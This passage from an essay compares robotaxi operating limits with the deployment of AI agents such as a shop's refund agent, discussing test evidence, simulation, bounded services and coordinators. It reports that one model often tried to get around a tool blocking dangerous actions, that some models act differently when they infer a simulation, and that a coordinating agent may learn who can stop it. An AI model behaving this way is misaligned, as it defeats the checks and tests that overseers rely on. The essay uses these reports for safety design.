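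Agents can also reason about their limits. When Anthropic tested how Mythos 5 would have responded to a tool that blocks dangerous actions, the model often tried similar actions to get around the block. A robotaxi's planner may also look for a way past an obstacle, but it cannot reinterpret a rule. But reasoning also lets an agent understand a limit that nobody programmed. Opus 4.7 continued its attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. A sensible design would let the model's judgement shrink its autonomy envelope but never widen it.

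Evidence for any particular agent is also limited. Waymo has 271 million rider-only miles on one kind of task, while a shop that handles 200 refund claims a day gets only 73,000 a year. If none went seriously wrong and the claims were independent, the 3/n rule would put the rate of serious errors below about 1 in 24,000. If the shop changed models every three months, it would have only about 18,000 claims for each model, enough to show a rate below about 1 in 6,000. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious as the four, but most of those transcripts came from quite different situations, so the search is weak evidence of how often a misconfigured test goes wrong.

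Software agents have an advantage in testing, because a company can run thousands of copies on recorded cases overnight. Simulating claims costs far less than simulating streets, and the results can be more realistic. But some models behave differently when they infer that they are in a simulation. A robotaxi's planner makes no such inference, as far as anyone knows, so a good simulator tests it more fairly.

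Companies have commercial reasons to widen an agent's domain or make it less cautious. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on impossible tasks, where the only rewarded behaviour was to accept failure and leave the obstacle alone. This is close to training a model to stop at the edge of its domain. Anthropic released a version without that training because employees found it much more usable and the company suspected that the training made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers the choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misbehaviour.

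Robotaxi companies face the same pressure. Waymo extended driverless freeway service to Austin after its June recall, and Tesla removed its safety monitors in stages. But a robotaxi company in California needs the DMV's permission to add a type of road, while a shop can raise its agent's refund cap from $100 to $500 on its own by editing one line. If the shop's insurer or regulator required one of Hsu and colleagues' expiring profiles, the shop would at least have to test the agent again.

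### Many bounded services

A company could avoid some of these problems by not building a general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argued that AI could develop as a large collection of services. Each would perform a bounded task, such as translating a document or checking a design, with limited time and resources. Together they could do everything people want from a general agent, including developing new services, without any single system pursuing broad, long-term goals. Drexler argued that people would not need general agents to get the benefits of advanced AI, though he did not claim that such agents were impossible.

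A robotaxi company already works somewhat like this, with separate software for the fleet, the route and the trajectory. The refund agent could be split in the same way, with one service to classify the claim, another to check the order and a third to make the payment. The payment service would not need a language model, so arguments or instructions in a message could not change its behavior.

Smaller domains are also much easier to test. If two services each face 1,000 combinations of conditions, testing them separately takes 2,000 tests, while testing a single agent that faces both sets at once takes a million. This saving holds only if the services seldom affect each other, and someone still has to test the connections between them. Hsu and colleagues warn that agents can jointly do what none of them is allowed to do alone. Long chains of services also bring back the problem of long runs.

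The main objection is economic. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that systems that choose their own actions will outcompete those that only answer questions, because they learn more and need less human work. He has been partly right, since companies now sell general agents that carry out whole projects, but many businesses still deploy them for one job at a time. Those agents are bounded services in Drexler's sense, except that each may contain a general model with abilities far beyond its job. A smaller model trained for one job would fit the proposal better but handle unusual cases somewhat less well.

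Bounded services also need a coordinator. If a general agent fills that role, it plans over the whole job and may learn who can stop it, which brings back most of the original problem. Among a robotaxi company's systems, the fleet software already has the longest planning horizon and the clearest incentive to prevent interruptions. The coordinator therefore needs a narrow envelope, frequent checkpoints and a tested stop mechanism more than the services it coordinates do.
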